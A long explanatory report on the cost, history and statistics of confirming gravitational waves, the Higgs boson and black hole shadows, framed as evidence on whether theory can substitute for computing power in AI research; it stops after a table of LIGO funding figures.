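# What it cost to confirm the Higgs boson, gravitational waves and black hole shadows, and what that implies for AI research limited by computing power

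## What was predicted, and how is the cost of testing it counted?

Physicists predicted gravitational waves, the Higgs boson and the shadow of a black hole from theory, decades before anyone could build an instrument to detect them. Albert Einstein derived gravitational waves from his theory of gravity in 1916, and detectors first registered one in 2015. Theorists published the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964, and two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27-kilometre ring accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, found the particle in 2012. James Bardeen calculated in 1973 how a black hole would look against a bright background, and a worldwide network of radio telescopes produced the first image of one in 2019. A few people made these predictions, mostly with pen and paper, but testing them took hundreds or thousands of people and, on some ways of counting,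 billions of dollars.

These theory-first predictions are useful evidence of how far good thinking can replace expensive experiments. That question now matters in practice for AI, because AI companies' research relies heavily on computing power, and forecasts of how far AI systems could speed up that research depend partly on whether better ideas can make up for a limited supply of it. To use the physics record, we first have to establish what the theorists predicted, what counts as confirming it, and which costs to include.

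### The three predictions

Gravitational waves are ripples in the geometry of space and time. Accelerating masses send them out at the speed of light, and they stretch and squeeze whatever they cross by a tiny fraction of its length, which physicists call the strain. Einstein did not reach them in a straight line. In February 1916, three months after completing general relativity, he wrote to the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild that there were no gravitational waves analogous to light waves. By June he had written a paper predicting them, as Chen, Nester and Ni recount in *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016). That paper contained a mathematical error, and Weinstein (2016), in *Einstein's Discovery of Gravitational Waves 1916-1918*, describes how objections from Gunnar Nordström and Erwin Schrödinger brought him to a corrected version in 1918. It included the quadrupole formula,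 which gives the power that a moving system radiates. For two bodies circling each other, in modern notation,

P = (32/5)(G/c⁵) I²ω⁶,

where I measures how the mass is spread out, ω is the orbital frequency, G is Newton's constant and c the speed of light. (Einstein's own result was too small by a factor of two, a slip that Arthur Eddington caught in 1922.) The theory still was not settled. The timeline in *When spacetime vibrates* (2025) includes a paper of 1936 in which Einstein and Nathan Rosen argued that the waves could not occur, and by Chen and colleagues' account theorists went on disputing whether the formula held for pairs of stars until about 1985.

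General relativity thus fixed how strong the waves from a given pair of bodies would be at a given distance, but not how many such pairs lie close enough for a detector to notice them merging. The factor G/c⁵ is about 10⁻⁵³ in standard units, and Einstein wrote in 1916 that the radiated power would have "a practically vanishing value" in every case he could imagine. But the power also depends on ω⁶, so it can be large for very dense objects, which can orbit each other many times a second. Neutron stars and black holes are dense enough, but astronomers did not yet know of them in 1916.

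The Higgs mechanism answers a different puzzle. The equations that physicists wanted to use for the weak force, which governs some kinds of radioactive decay, have a symmetry that seems to demand massless force-carrying particles, yet observation implied that these carriers are heavy. In 1964 François Englert and Robert Brout, then Peter Higgs, then Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble showed that a field filling all of space could give the carriers mass while the equations kept their symmetry. The Higgs boson is the particle that belongs to this field. Ellis (2026), in *The search for the Higgs Boson and the EBH mechanism*, points out that only one of the 1964 papers, the second of Higgs's two, explicitly mentions a massive particle of this kind. Its mass is

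m = √(2λ) v,

where v is the strength of the field in empty space, which the masses of the force carriers reveal, and λ is the strength with which the field acts on itself, about which the theory is silent. So the theory fixed nearly everything about the boson except its mass. Mättig and Stöltzner (2018), in *Model Choice and Crucial Tests*, add that for any assumed mass physicists could calculate unambiguously how the boson would be produced and how it would decay.

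In 1975, Ellis, Mary Gaillard and Dimitri Nanopoulos wrote the first systematic survey of how the Higgs boson might show itself, and apologised to experimenters for having "no idea what is the mass of the Higgs boson". Nuclear data then ruled out only masses below about 0.02 GeV (a proton weighs a little under 1 GeV), and the theory stays consistent only if the mass is below about 800 GeV, so the range to search spanned a factor of roughly 40,000.

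A black hole's shadow is the dark region, ringed by light, that a distant observer would see around it. Gravity bends passing light, and rays that come too close spiral in and never reach the observer. For a black hole that does not rotate, the critical distance is √27, or about 5.2, gravitational radii, where a gravitational radius is GM/c² and M is the black hole's mass. The shadow is therefore about 10.4 gravitational radii across, roughly two and a half times as wide as the event horizon, the surface from which nothing returns. David Hilbert found this number in 1916, according to Falcke (2022), *The road towards imaging a black hole*. Bardeen's 1973 paper treated a rotating black hole, and in 1979 Jean-Pierre Luminet calculated how a black hole would look inside a thin glowing disc of gas.

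Falcke, Melia and Agol (2000), in *Viewing the Shadow of the Black Hole at the Galactic Center*, wrote that Bardeen's calculation had been "of mere theoretical interest" when he made it. They turned it into an observing proposal. They simulated light travelling through glowing, transparent gas around a black hole, blurred the image as interstellar gas and a real telescope array would, and found that the dark patch was still visible at short enough radio wavelengths. For Sagittarius A*, the compact object at the centre of our galaxy, they predicted a diameter of 30 ± 7 microarcseconds. One microarcsecond is about the width of a human hair in New York seen from the Netherlands.

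The theory fixed the size of the shadow relative to the black hole's mass, with only about 10 per cent uncertainty from the unknown spin, but it did not predict the masses of the black holes astronomers might observe. Better measurements of stars orbiting Sagittarius A* doubled its estimated mass, which increased the expected size of its shadow to about 50 microarcseconds. For the black hole in the galaxy M87, one group claimed in 2009 that the mass was three times the value from the 1990s, which would make the shadow large enough to resolve, but another group disagreed. According to Falcke, nobody really knew which group was right until the team saw its own data in 2018.

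| Phenomenon | Predicted | First serious search | Confirmed | Years from prediction to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 1958 | 2015 | 99 |
| Higgs boson | 1964 | 1989 | 2012 | 48 |
| Black hole shadow | 1973 | 1998 | 2019 | 46 |

Some of these dates are judgement calls. The date for gravitational waves is fairly safe, since the American physicist Joseph Weber began work on detectors in 1958. For the Higgs boson, 1989 is the year CERN's previous collider, LEP, started taking data. Mättig and Stöltzner judge that essentially no earlier experiment was sensitive enough, whereas *Higgs Turns 10* (2022) puts the start of the quest in the mid-1980s. The 1998 date for the shadow marks a test with only two telescopes, which could estimate the size of Sagittarius A* but could not make an image. The predictions are just as hard to date. The wait for the shadow falls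 to 19 years if counted from the proposal of 2000, and rises to 103 if counted from Hilbert. On any of these choices, a long time passed before anyone searched in earnest. On the table's dates, it was 42 years for gravitational waves and 25 for each of the others.

### What counts as confirmation

Confirmation means detecting the predicted phenomenon at the statistical standard of its field, which for a discovery in particle physics is five sigma. Ordinary processes, called the background, produce events that resemble the signal, and the number of these events fluctuates at random. Sigma is the typical size of those fluctuations. Background alone would produce an excess of five sigma or more about once in 3.5 million tries. This does not mean that the theory has a 1 in 3.5 million chance of being wrong.

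The two LHC experiments that found the Higgs boson each reached five sigma. LIGO, the American observatory that detected gravitational waves, recorded two events at that level in the first 130 days of observing with its upgraded detectors. The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) team, which produced the black hole image, relied more on repetition. At least two independent groups did every step of the analysis with their own software, and the ring appeared in observations from separate days.

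A high sigma is only as reliable as the background estimate used to calculate it. Weber announced in 1969 that his detectors, large metal cylinders about 1,000 kilometres apart, had picked up gravitational waves. A year later he reported a pattern in the signals that exceeded six sigma, but physicists now regard those signals as spurious.

Indirect evidence falls outside this definition, though it can be very strong. In 1978 Joseph Taylor announced that a pair of neutron stars was spiralling together at the rate the quadrupole formula predicts, and later data match the prediction to within a few parts in a thousand. Anyone who accepts that as confirmation can date the confirmation of gravitational waves almost four decades earlier and leave out the cost of LIGO. The case for requiring direct detection is that LIGO measured the waves themselves, while the neutron stars showed only that the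 pair was losing energy.

Detecting a signal also does not test every claim of the theory behind it. CERN, in *The Large Hadron Collider*, describes the 2012 discovery as having "confirmed the mechanism predicted in 1964". Mättig and Stöltzner give a more careful account that fits the evidence of that year better. The data showed a new particle with a suitable mass in two of its expected decay modes, at about the expected rates. Rival theories, some with five Higgs bosons and some with a Higgs boson made of smaller parts, also contain a particle that could look much like this one. Telling them apart takes precise measurements of how strongly the boson couples to other particles, and that work went on for years after the announcement. In the survey that Mättig and Stöltzner analyse, LHC physicists in autumn 2011 were rather undecided about whether the standard version of the boson would turn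 up.

The EHT team used the M87 image to measure the black hole's mass, so the image cannot also serve as a fully independent check on the predicted shadow size, which depends on that mass. Sagittarius A* gives a cleaner test because astronomers had already measured its mass from stellar orbits. There the EHT's methods relate the observed ring to the theoretical shadow with an error of 10 to 20 per cent, so the test cannot rule out alternative theories of gravity whose predicted shadow sizes differ from Einstein's by less than this.

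### Counting the cost

Published totals for the cost of an experiment often omit much of the labour. CERN puts construction of the LHC at 4,332 million Swiss francs in a table headed "Materials", which taken literally excludes staff. The total also includes only CERN's share of the detectors, 493 million of about 1,500 million francs, because the collaborations that run them raise their own funds. A usable figure therefore has to state whether it covers construction, operation, labour or some mix.

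The full cost of a result covers everything it relied on, including shared facilities, while the marginal cost covers only what people spent on that result, given what already existed. The gap is widest for the black hole image. The US National Science Foundation's *Astronomers capture first image of a black hole* puts the agency's direct funding of Event Horizon Telescope research at over $28 million across two decades, but the project linked eight telescopes already paid for from other budgets.

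Few of these facilities served a single purpose. The LHC uses a tunnel that CERN dug for LEP, hosts nine experiments, and was meant from the start to look for new physics as well as the Higgs boson. LIGO has gone on to detect mergers about once a week. One could split the cost according to running time, number of discoveries or the funders' intentions, but each method would give a different answer. It is safer to report the full cost and name what else the money bought.

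Budgets for these projects are in Swiss francs, dollars and euros, and cover periods of ten or twenty years. Amounts are easiest to check in the original currency and the prices of the time, and any conversion should be marked as approximate.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a group of universities built a telescope 24 years ago for $100 million and has since spent another $100 million running it. A small team now adds a receiver for $2 million, spends $1 million on salaries, uses 1 per cent of the telescope's total observing time to date, and finds an object that a theorist had predicted. The marginal cost is $3 million. Including 1 per cent of the cost of building and running the telescope raises it to $5 million. Including all of that cost raises it to $203 million. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, the original construction money is worth about $200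 million today, which pushes the full cost past $300 million. The $3 million is the relevant figure for a funder who already owns the telescope, while someone who wants to know what the discovery would cost starting from nothing needs the largest figure.

The choice also affects what one concludes about theory. Theoretical insight may have removed experimental costs by telling experimenters what to look for, sparing them instruments they would otherwise have built. It may only have postponed the full cost until the technology was ready. It may also have concentrated the spending in one enormous machine instead of many smaller exploratory ones. More than one of these could be true of the same project, and a low marginal cost can look like a saving when an earlier budget paid for the rest. Separating these effects requires looking at the actual costs, the largest of which was for the Higgs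 boson.

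## What did it take to find the Higgs boson?

Physicists looked for the Higgs boson at three large colliders over more than twenty years. The first two did not find it, but they narrowed the range of masses it could have. From 1989, CERN's LEP collider smashed electrons into their antiparticles, positrons. These collisions can make a Higgs boson together with a Z boson, one of the heavy carriers of the weak force, if they have enough energy for both. The Z boson weighs about 91 GeV and LEP's collisions reached a little over 200 GeV, which limited the search to Higgs masses up to about 115 GeV. The LEP experiments excluded every mass below 114.4 GeV with 95 per cent confidence, which is the usual standard for ruling out a mass and much looser than five sigma. The boson turned out to weigh about 125 GeV, roughly 11 GeV above that limit.

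The Tevatron, at Fermilab near Chicago, collided protons with antiprotons at far higher energies, but these collisions also produced far more debris that could hide a Higgs boson. By 2010 its experiments had excluded only the band from 162 to 166 GeV. Later they found a broad excess of events between 120 and 135 GeV. The excess at 125 GeV was 2.8 sigma (ATLAS Collaboration, 2012, *Observation of a new particle*), too weak to claim a discovery. The Higgs boson also slightly alters the properties of other particles, and precise measurements of those properties implied a mass below about 152 GeV (CMS Collaboration, 2012, *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV*). ATLAS and CMS are the two LHC detectors that found the boson, and their collaborations reported the discovery in these papers.

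CERN dates the first ideas for the LHC to the early 1980s, before LEP was running. The plan was to reuse LEP's tunnel for protons. Protons are about 2,000 times heavier than electrons and lose far less energy as they go round a ring, so they could reach much higher energies in the same tunnel if engineers could build magnets strong enough to bend the beams. The design needed 1,232 superconducting bending magnets, each 15 metres long and cooled to 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. CERN's governing council approved construction in December 1994, a year after the US Congress had cancelled a larger American machine, the Superconducting Super Collider. Construction lasted from 1996 to 2008.

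The first protons circulated in the LHC in September 2008. Within two weeks, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets damaged part of the accelerator, which delayed the first collisions until 23 November 2009. High-energy running began in March 2010. By early 2012, searches at the three colliders had excluded nearly every mass below 600 GeV, leaving some gaps between 116 and 127 GeV. Both LHC experiments had also seen an excess near 125 GeV, of 2.9 sigma in ATLAS and 3.1 in CMS. They collected more than half of the data behind the discovery between April and June 2012, and announced the new particle on 4 July.

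### What the money paid for

CERN spent 3,756 million of its 4,332 million francs on the accelerator, including research and development, testing, and work on the smaller accelerators that feed it. Another 83 million paid for its share of the computing, and the rest paid for its share of the detectors and the caverns that house them. Counting the full cost of the detectors raises the total to about 5,300 million francs. This total excludes LEP's tunnel, the cost of running the machine, nearly all of the salaries, and most of the computing, which other countries paid for.

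The salaries were substantial. Live Science's *Higgs and the Atom Smasher* counts 2,900 scientists in ATLAS and 3,275 physicists in CMS, including 1,535 students. If each cost $100,000 a year, a round number for illustration, the total would have been about $600 million a year. Even a complete payroll might understate the value of the work because, as Alison points out in *The Physics Behind the Discovery of the Higgs Boson*, these physicists earn much less than bankers or engineers who often do very similar work.

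The best-known cost estimate for the discovery is $13.25 billion, from the July 2012 Forbes article "How Much Does It Cost To Find A Higgs Boson?" The article's opening, quoted on a web forum by Brass (2012) in *Physicists show evidence of new subatomic particle*, gives about $4.75 billion for building the LHC and about $5.5 billion for the experiments, with CERN paying about 20 per cent of the latter. De Almeida Dias (2015), in *What is the most expensive thing in the scientist world*, cites the same article for running costs of about $1 billion a year and for the long stop after the 2008 fault. Adding three years of running costs, roughly the time from the restart to the announcement, gives exactly $13.25 billion. The IBTimes version, *Forbes: Finding The Higgs Boson Cost $13.25 Billion*, rounds the experiments down to $5 billion, so the parts no longer add up to the total for any whole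 number of years.

| Item | Forbes (billion dollars) | CERN (million francs) |
|---|---|---|
| Building the accelerator | 4.75 | 3,756 |
| Experiments | 5.5 | 493 (CERN's share of about 1,500) |
| Computing | not listed separately | 83 (CERN's share) |
| Running costs | 3 (three years) | not included |
| Total | 13.25 | 4,332 |

The cost of the experiments is the least reliable part of the Forbes sum. In 2010, *Cost comparisons* in the CERN Bulletin equated 4.6 billion francs with $4 billion. At that rate, the 1,500 million francs for all the detectors is about $1.3 billion, less than a quarter of the $5.5 billion that Forbes counted. The Bulletin also put the materials for ATLAS or CMS at about one year's budget of a large Formula 1 team, which it listed as 535 million francs. That fits CERN's total better than Forbes's. A fifth of the Forbes figure is $1.1 billion, more than twice CERN's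 published detector share, so Forbes may have included staff or other costs that CERN's table omits. Live Science's figure of $10 billion for building the LHC is close to the Forbes sum without the running costs. Alison also puts the total at about $10 billion and says that this excludes salaries, which is hard to reconcile with CERN's materials total.

Even with correct inputs, the $13.25 billion total would cover more than the search for the Higgs boson. It includes the whole accelerator and running costs for years in which the LHC also collided lead ions and supplied data to other experiments. But it leaves out LEP and the Tevatron, which had already excluded much of the mass range. CMS describes finding or excluding the boson as "one of the primary scientific goals" of the LHC, so the search accounts for a large share of the cost, but nobody can say exactly how large.

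Counting only the share of data used for the discovery gives a much lower cost. Physicists count collisions in inverse femtobarns, each equal to about 100 million million. Each experiment used about 11 inverse femtobarns for the discovery. *Study of Higgs boson pair production* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) analyses another 308, recorded between 2015 and 2024. The discovery therefore used about 3.3 per cent of the collisions, and 3.3 per cent of 5,300 million francs is around 175 million. But no funder could have bought 3 per cent of a collider, so the full cost is the better answer to what it took to find the boson. The data share mainly shows how much else the collider has been used for.

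### From collisions to usable data

The LHC's beams consist of bunches of about 100 billion protons each. When two bunches cross inside a detector, nearly all the protons miss each other, and in 2012 an average crossing produced about 20 collisions. At that spring's highest luminosity, roughly 700 million collisions a second occurred in ATLAS. According to Live Science, the detector's raw output would fill 100,000 CDs every second, while the data it recorded would fill 27 CDs a minute, or about one part in 220,000.

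The trigger is the fast selection that decides which collisions to keep. In CMS it had two stages. First, dedicated electronics used a coarse version of the signals to pick out at most 100,000 promising crossings a second. They had less than 4 microseconds for each decision, while a buffer held the full data. A farm of processors then reconstructed those crossings in more detail and sent about 500 a second to storage.

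The experiments permanently lose whatever the trigger rejects, so physicists have to decide in advance what a valuable collision looks like. Theory made this much easier by predicting the boson's decays for any assumed mass. ATLAS kept events with an energetic electron or muon, or with two energetic photons, and its photon trigger caught more than 99 per cent of the events that would have passed the final selection. As the beams became more intense, ATLAS raised its thresholds to keep the event rate manageable. It required 20 GeV from each photon in 2011, and 35 GeV from one and 25 GeV from the other in 2012. The drawback is that the trigger could discard the decays of a new particle if they were unforeseen and low in energy.

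The theory did not predict the Higgs boson's mass, and this also affected the design of the detectors. The most likely decays depend on the mass, so the CMS team planned from the start to search for pairs of photons, Z bosons, W bosons, tau leptons and bottom quarks. The resulting detector could find a Higgs boson over a broad range of masses, and most other new particles too. If physicists had known the mass, they might have been able to build a more specialised detector, but it would have been less useful for anything else.

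Software reconstructs particles from the stored electrical signals. In the CMS tracker, 66 million silicon pixels and 9.3 million silicon strips register the points where charged particles pass, and outside the tracker 75,848 lead tungstate crystals measure the energy of electrons and photons. The software joins the points into tracks, matches tracks to deposits of energy and identifies each particle. It can then use the energies and directions of two photons to calculate the mass of whatever decayed into them. The masses calculated from Higgs boson decays cluster around one value, while those from background pairs spread smoothly over the whole range. Photons usually leave no track, so with 20 collisions in one crossing it is hard to tell which collision produced a given pair. ATLAS used the depth and direction of the energy deposits to locate the source to within about 15 millimetres. Both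 teams calibrated their energy measurements on Z bosons, whose mass physicists already knew precisely.

A network of computing centres reconstructed the data, ran the analyses and simulated collisions. For CMS, it consisted of a main centre at CERN, seven large centres elsewhere, more than 50 medium-sized ones and many smaller ones at universities and national laboratories. These centres and their equivalents for the other experiments form the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid. IBTimes puts the LHC's computing at $286 million a year, over a quarter of the $1 billion in annual running costs and about twelve times its figure for electricity. The source of that estimate is unclear, but it suggests that processing the data was a major running cost.

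Physicists use simulation to predict what the detector should record if the boson exists and if it does not. One set of programs generates artificial collisions according to the theory, and another, called Geant, tracks every particle through a model of the detector. The analysts then correct the simulated results where they disagree with real data. They also estimate some backgrounds directly from real data. In the search for decays to four leptons (here, electrons or muons), ATLAS simulated the main background, which comes from pairs of Z bosons. For the rest, mostly debris from other particles that resembles a lepton, it counted real events that narrowly failed the selection and extrapolated from them. In the photon-pair search, it fitted a smooth curve to the data and looked for a bump above the curve.

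The final safeguard was blinding. An analyst who can see a small bump while adjusting the selection may unintentionally choose the settings that enlarge it. This was a real danger because, after the hints from 2011, everyone knew to look near 125 GeV. CMS fixed its procedures before examining the data in the region where a signal might appear. ATLAS froze its photon and four-lepton selections before looking at the 2012 data. In its search for W bosons, it also kept the region from 110 to 140 GeV hidden until the predicted background matched the data elsewhere.

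### From 200,000 bosons to 13 events

The number of Higgs bosons an experiment should produce is

N = σ × L,

where L is the integrated luminosity and σ is the cross-section, a measure of how likely a collision is to make the particle. Multiplying by the branching ratio, the fraction of bosons that decay in a particular way, gives the number of those decays. The ATLAS paper supplies all the inputs for a 125 GeV boson. The LHC ran at a collision energy of 7 TeV (7,000 GeV) in 2011 and 8 TeV in 2012.

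| | 2011 | 2012 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-section (femtobarns) | 17,500 | 22,300 | |
| Integrated luminosity (inverse femtobarns) | 4.8 | 5.8 | 10.6 |
| Higgs bosons produced | 84,000 | 129,000 | 213,000 |
| Cross-section × branching ratio to four leptons (femtobarns) | 2.2 | 2.8 | |
| Decays to four leptons | 11 | 16 | 27 |

About a million billion collisions thus produced some 213,000 Higgs bosons, or one for every 5 billion collisions. Only about one boson in 8,000 decays to four leptons through a pair of Z bosons, which leaves about 27. Most of these are lost in detection and selection, because one undetected or poorly measured lepton is enough to exclude an event. ATLAS expected to find 5.3 of them within 5 GeV of the boson's mass, along with 4.9 background events, and it observed 13 events in total.

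Ignoring uncertainty in the background estimate, background alone would produce 13 or more events about once in 650 tries, or roughly three sigma. The full ATLAS analysis, which also used the mass of each event, reached 3.6 sigma in this channel. CMS saw nine events where it expected 3.8 from background, for 3.2 sigma. Four-lepton events are rare, but about a dozen candidates are meaningful evidence because few other processes look like them.

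For decays to photon pairs, by contrast, ATLAS selected about 59,000 pairs, of which the theory predicted only about 190 came from Higgs bosons. The signal appeared as a narrow bump on a large, smooth background. This channel gave 4.5 sigma in ATLAS and 4.1 in CMS, both more than expected. The signal was 1.8 ± 0.5 times the predicted strength in ATLAS and 1.6 ± 0.4 times in CMS, so the excess over the prediction could easily be chance.

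### How significant was the signal?

Combining all the decays they studied, ATLAS reported 5.9 sigma and CMS 5.0. These are local significances, which give the chance that background would produce an excess at least that large at one particular mass. The theory did not predict the boson's mass, so both teams searched a whole range, and a random bump could have appeared anywhere in it. If someone checks 100 independent masses, for example, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand fluctuation at one or more of them is almost 10 per cent. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect and correct for it by calculating a global significance for the whole range.

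The ratio of the global probability to the local one is the trial factor. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, derived a widely used approximation for it. In the common case it is

trial factor ≈ 1 + √(π/2) × N × Z,

where N here stands for the effective number of independent regions in the range and Z for the local significance. A detector that measures mass more sharply divides the range into more regions and so pays a larger penalty. For ATLAS, the correction over the range from 110 to 600 GeV lowered 5.9 sigma to 5.1. That is a trial factor of about 100, which corresponds to roughly 13 independent regions.

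The global significance depends on the mass range considered. ATLAS also gave 5.3 sigma for 110 to 150 GeV, close to the range that earlier searches had left open, which implies a trial factor of about 30. CMS gave 4.6 sigma for 115 to 130 GeV and 4.5 sigma for 110 to 145 GeV, with trial factors of about 7 and 12. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) puts the factors in the LHC Higgs searches at 20 to 30, which matches only the ATLAS result for 110 to 150 GeV. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) argues that the choice of range is partly a matter of scientific judgement. It adds that repeatedly checking data as they accumulate also makes it more likely that chance alone will produce an apparent signal.

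By the stricter, global measure, only ATLAS passed five sigma in July 2012. The CMS shortfall matters less because the two experiments used separate detectors and separate collisions, yet measured nearly the same mass, 126.0 GeV in ATLAS and 125.3 in CMS, each with an uncertainty of about 0.6. Given the mass ATLAS had found, the CMS excess near it needed little correction for the range of masses searched. Luck also played some part in the timing. For a boson that behaved as predicted, ATLAS expected 4.9 sigma from its data and observed 6.0 before allowing for uncertainties in its energy measurements, while CMS expected 5.8 and observed 5.0.

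Not knowing the mass lowered the significance of the ATLAS result from 5.9 to 5.1 sigma. Significance grows roughly as the square root of the amount of data, so ATLAS could have made up the difference with about a third more collisions, or less than two months of running at the 2012 rate. The unknown mass had a much larger effect on the scale of the machine, which had to cover the whole mass range that earlier colliders had not excluded.

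### What physicists have still to test

Measurements since 2012 have agreed, within their uncertainties, with the theory's predictions for how the boson interacts with other particles. The main untested prediction is the strength of its self-coupling, the interaction in which three Higgs bosons meet at a point. This depends on a number λ, which physicists could calculate once they had measured the boson's mass, because m = √(2λ) v. With a mass m of 125 GeV and a field strength v of 246 GeV, λ is about 0.13. Measuring the self-coupling would test the formula for the energy stored in the Higgs field, which physicists have so far checked only close to the field's present value.

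The direct way to measure it is to look for collisions that produce two Higgs bosons, which are more than a thousand times rarer than collisions that produce one. At a collision energy of 13 TeV the predicted cross-section is about 33 femtobarns, so the 140 inverse femtobarns of data that ATLAS recorded between 2015 and 2018 should contain about 4,600 pairs. In one of the cleanest channels, one boson decays to two bottom quarks and the other to two photons. Only 0.26 per cent of pairs decay this way, which leaves about 12 events before any losses in the detector.

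The self-coupling is also hard to measure because pairs can arise with or without it, and quantum interference makes the two contributions partly cancel. The production rate is therefore lowest when the self-coupling is about 2.3 times its predicted value and rises on either side, so the same number of pairs can fit two quite different self-couplings. The pairs' energies help to distinguish between them. The latest limits on the self-coupling, at 95 per cent confidence, are still wide.

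| Result | Data (inverse femtobarns) | Upper limit on pair rate (prediction = 1) | Allowed self-coupling (prediction = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS, several decay channels (2025) | 138 | 3.5 | −1.35 to 6.37 |
| ATLAS, bottom quarks and photons only (2025) | 308 | 3.7 | −1.6 to 6.6 |
| ATLAS and CMS combined (2026) | 126 to 140 each | 2.5 | −0.71 to 6.1 |

The first row comes from *Combination of searches for nonresonant Higgs boson pair production in proton-proton collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2025). The second comes from the ATLAS study of the 308 inverse femtobarns from 2015 to 2024. With the extra data, a single channel came close to matching a combination of several. The third comes from the first joint search by the two experiments, *Combination of ATLAS and CMS searches for Higgs boson pair production* (ATLAS and CMS Collaborations, 2026). They measured a pair rate of 0.8 times the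 prediction, with an uncertainty of nearly one and a significance of only 1.1 sigma. Every range in the table includes zero, so the experiments have not yet shown that the Higgs boson interacts with itself.

The main remedy is more collisions. The predicted signal should have given the combined search 1.3 sigma, so reaching five would take about 15 times the data if the methods did not improve, or around 2,000 inverse femtobarns for each experiment. The usual target for CERN's planned upgrade, the High-Luminosity LHC, is about 3,000. CERN plans to stop the LHC in July 2026 for about four years, restart the upgraded machine in mid-2030 and run it for at least another decade. *How Much Does A Large Hadron Collider Cost?*, on the price-listing website ThePricer, puts the materials for the upgrade at roughly 1,600 million francs. The site is no authority on accelerators, so the figure is at best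 a rough guide. If it is right, the upgrade will cost more than a third of CERN's original 4,332 million, with staff excluded from both figures.

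## What did it take to detect gravitational waves?

Confirming gravitational waves cost less than finding the Higgs boson but took about twice as long. By the time physicists announced the first detection in February 2016, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had spent about $1.1 billion on LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, roughly a quarter of what the LHC and its detectors cost to build. LIGO has two sites about 3,000 kilometres apart, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana. The main obstacle was noise, because gravitational waves from even the most violent events in the universe barely move anything on Earth.

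### The size of the signal

A gravitational wave changes distances by a tiny fraction, the strain h. LIGO compares the lengths of two perpendicular arms, each L = 4 kilometres long, and a wave makes them differ by

ΔL = h × L.

The first gravitational wave detected had a peak strain of 1.0 × 10⁻²¹, according to the discovery paper, Abbott (2016), *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*. Each detector arm is 4,000 metres long, so the arms' lengths differed by at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about 1/400 of a proton's diameter (about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres).

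NSF usually gives a much smaller number for the change in arm length. NSF's *Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO)*, part of the agency's budget request for 2025, puts the expected change at 1/10,000 of a proton's diameter for a strain of about 10⁻²². That strain would change the arms by about 1/4,000 of a proton's diameter, so the figure is loose as a description of a typical signal but fits the detectors' sensitivity better. The 2015 signal was 24 times as strong as the typical noise in the search that measured it. A wave of the same shape but 1/24 as strong would have been lost in the noise, and it would have changed the arms by almost exactly 1/10,000 of a proton's diameter.

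The wave was this weak even though the two black holes that produced it turned about three times the Sun's mass into gravitational waves when they merged. The merger happened about 1.3 billion light-years away, and strain is inversely proportional to distance. A detector that is twice as sensitive can therefore detect a given merger twice as far away and survey eight times the volume of space. Longer arms would also have increased the signal, but NSF settled on 4 kilometres because they would have needed a larger site and cost more to build.

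### From metal cylinders to laser beams

A passing gravitational wave would make one of Joseph Weber's metal cylinders ring only if the wave's frequency was close to the cylinder's natural frequency. Other groups later built cooled versions, but none of them detected a wave either.

An interferometer is not restricted to one pitch. It splits a laser beam in two, sends the halves along perpendicular arms to mirrors, and recombines them. If one arm becomes slightly longer than the other, the returning light waves shift relative to each other and the amount of light reaching a sensor changes. Two Soviet physicists, Gertsenshtein and Pustovoit, suggested using interferometers in 1962. Rainer Weiss, who had begun thinking about such a detector for a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), analysed its main sources of noise in 1972.

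NSF began supporting early studies in 1975. In 1984 the project reached the National Science Board, which governs the agency. According to a Board statement carried by SpaceNews, an advisory committee warned of large risks and uncertainties but judged the work "worth a substantial investment". The Board approved construction in 1990.

Congress was harder to persuade. *LIGO* (1999), a news report from the American Institute of Physics, describes a 1990 hearing at which a member of the House asked NSF's director, if nobody built the observatory, "What's the great loss?" Appropriators in both chambers removed the construction money, and NSF ended up with $500,000 for research. In 1991 the House again offered only $500,000, but the Senate provided the full $23.5 million NSF had asked for, and the final bill included that amount.

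In February 1992 NSF announced the two sites, with members of Congress who represented them in attendance. Inside Science's *How To Kill A Gravitational Wave* (2016), an opinion column, attributes LIGO's survival more to this local support and the promise of jobs than to its scientific merits. That may be too strong, since Congress had restored the money before the announcement. The column also cites a Congressional Research Service study of 30 large science projects, which traced many of their cost overruns to underfunding by Congress in earlier years. Underfunding such a project can raise its final cost as well as delay its results.

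LIGO opened its Livingston site in 1999 and began observing in 2002. Detectors in Germany, Italy and Japan also started up in the early 2000s, and the four projects observed together in various combinations until 2011. They detected no gravitational waves, so they could only set upper limits on how strong or common the waves might be.

This did not contradict general relativity, because estimates of how often mergers happen were extremely uncertain. Even after the first detection, physicists could only estimate that black holes merge between 2 and 400 times a year in each cubic gigaparsec, a cube about 3.3 billion light-years on a side. This range excluded only the lowest earlier predictions. Nobody could have calculated in advance how sensitive a detector had to be, just as nobody could calculate the energy a collider needed to make the Higgs boson.

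Congress approved an upgrade, Advanced LIGO, in 2008, when the original detectors had not found any gravitational waves. The upgrade kept the sites and the vacuum tubes but replaced much of the equipment inside. By September 2015, the new detectors were 3 to 5 times as sensitive as the old ones at frequencies between 100 and 300 hertz, so they could survey 27 to 125 times the volume. For black holes like the ones they found, 16 days of usable data covered about ten times as much space and time as all previous searches combined.

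### What the money covered

Published totals for LIGO range from $300 million to $1.4 billion, mainly because they cover different periods and different kinds of spending.

| Amount | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost $300 million | 1999 | Building the original observatory |
| $205 million | Completed 2015 | NSF's share of the Advanced LIGO upgrade |
| About $40 million | Completed 2015 | Parts and services for the upgrade from Britain, Germany and Australia |
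| $1.1 billion | 2016 | NSF's cumulative spending |
| About $1.4 billion | About 2022 | NSF's construction, upgrades, operations and research awards |
| $45 million to $49 million a year | 2023 to 2025 | Operating and maintaining both sites |
| Nearly $10 million a year | 2024 | NSF's support for US scientists who work with LIGO |

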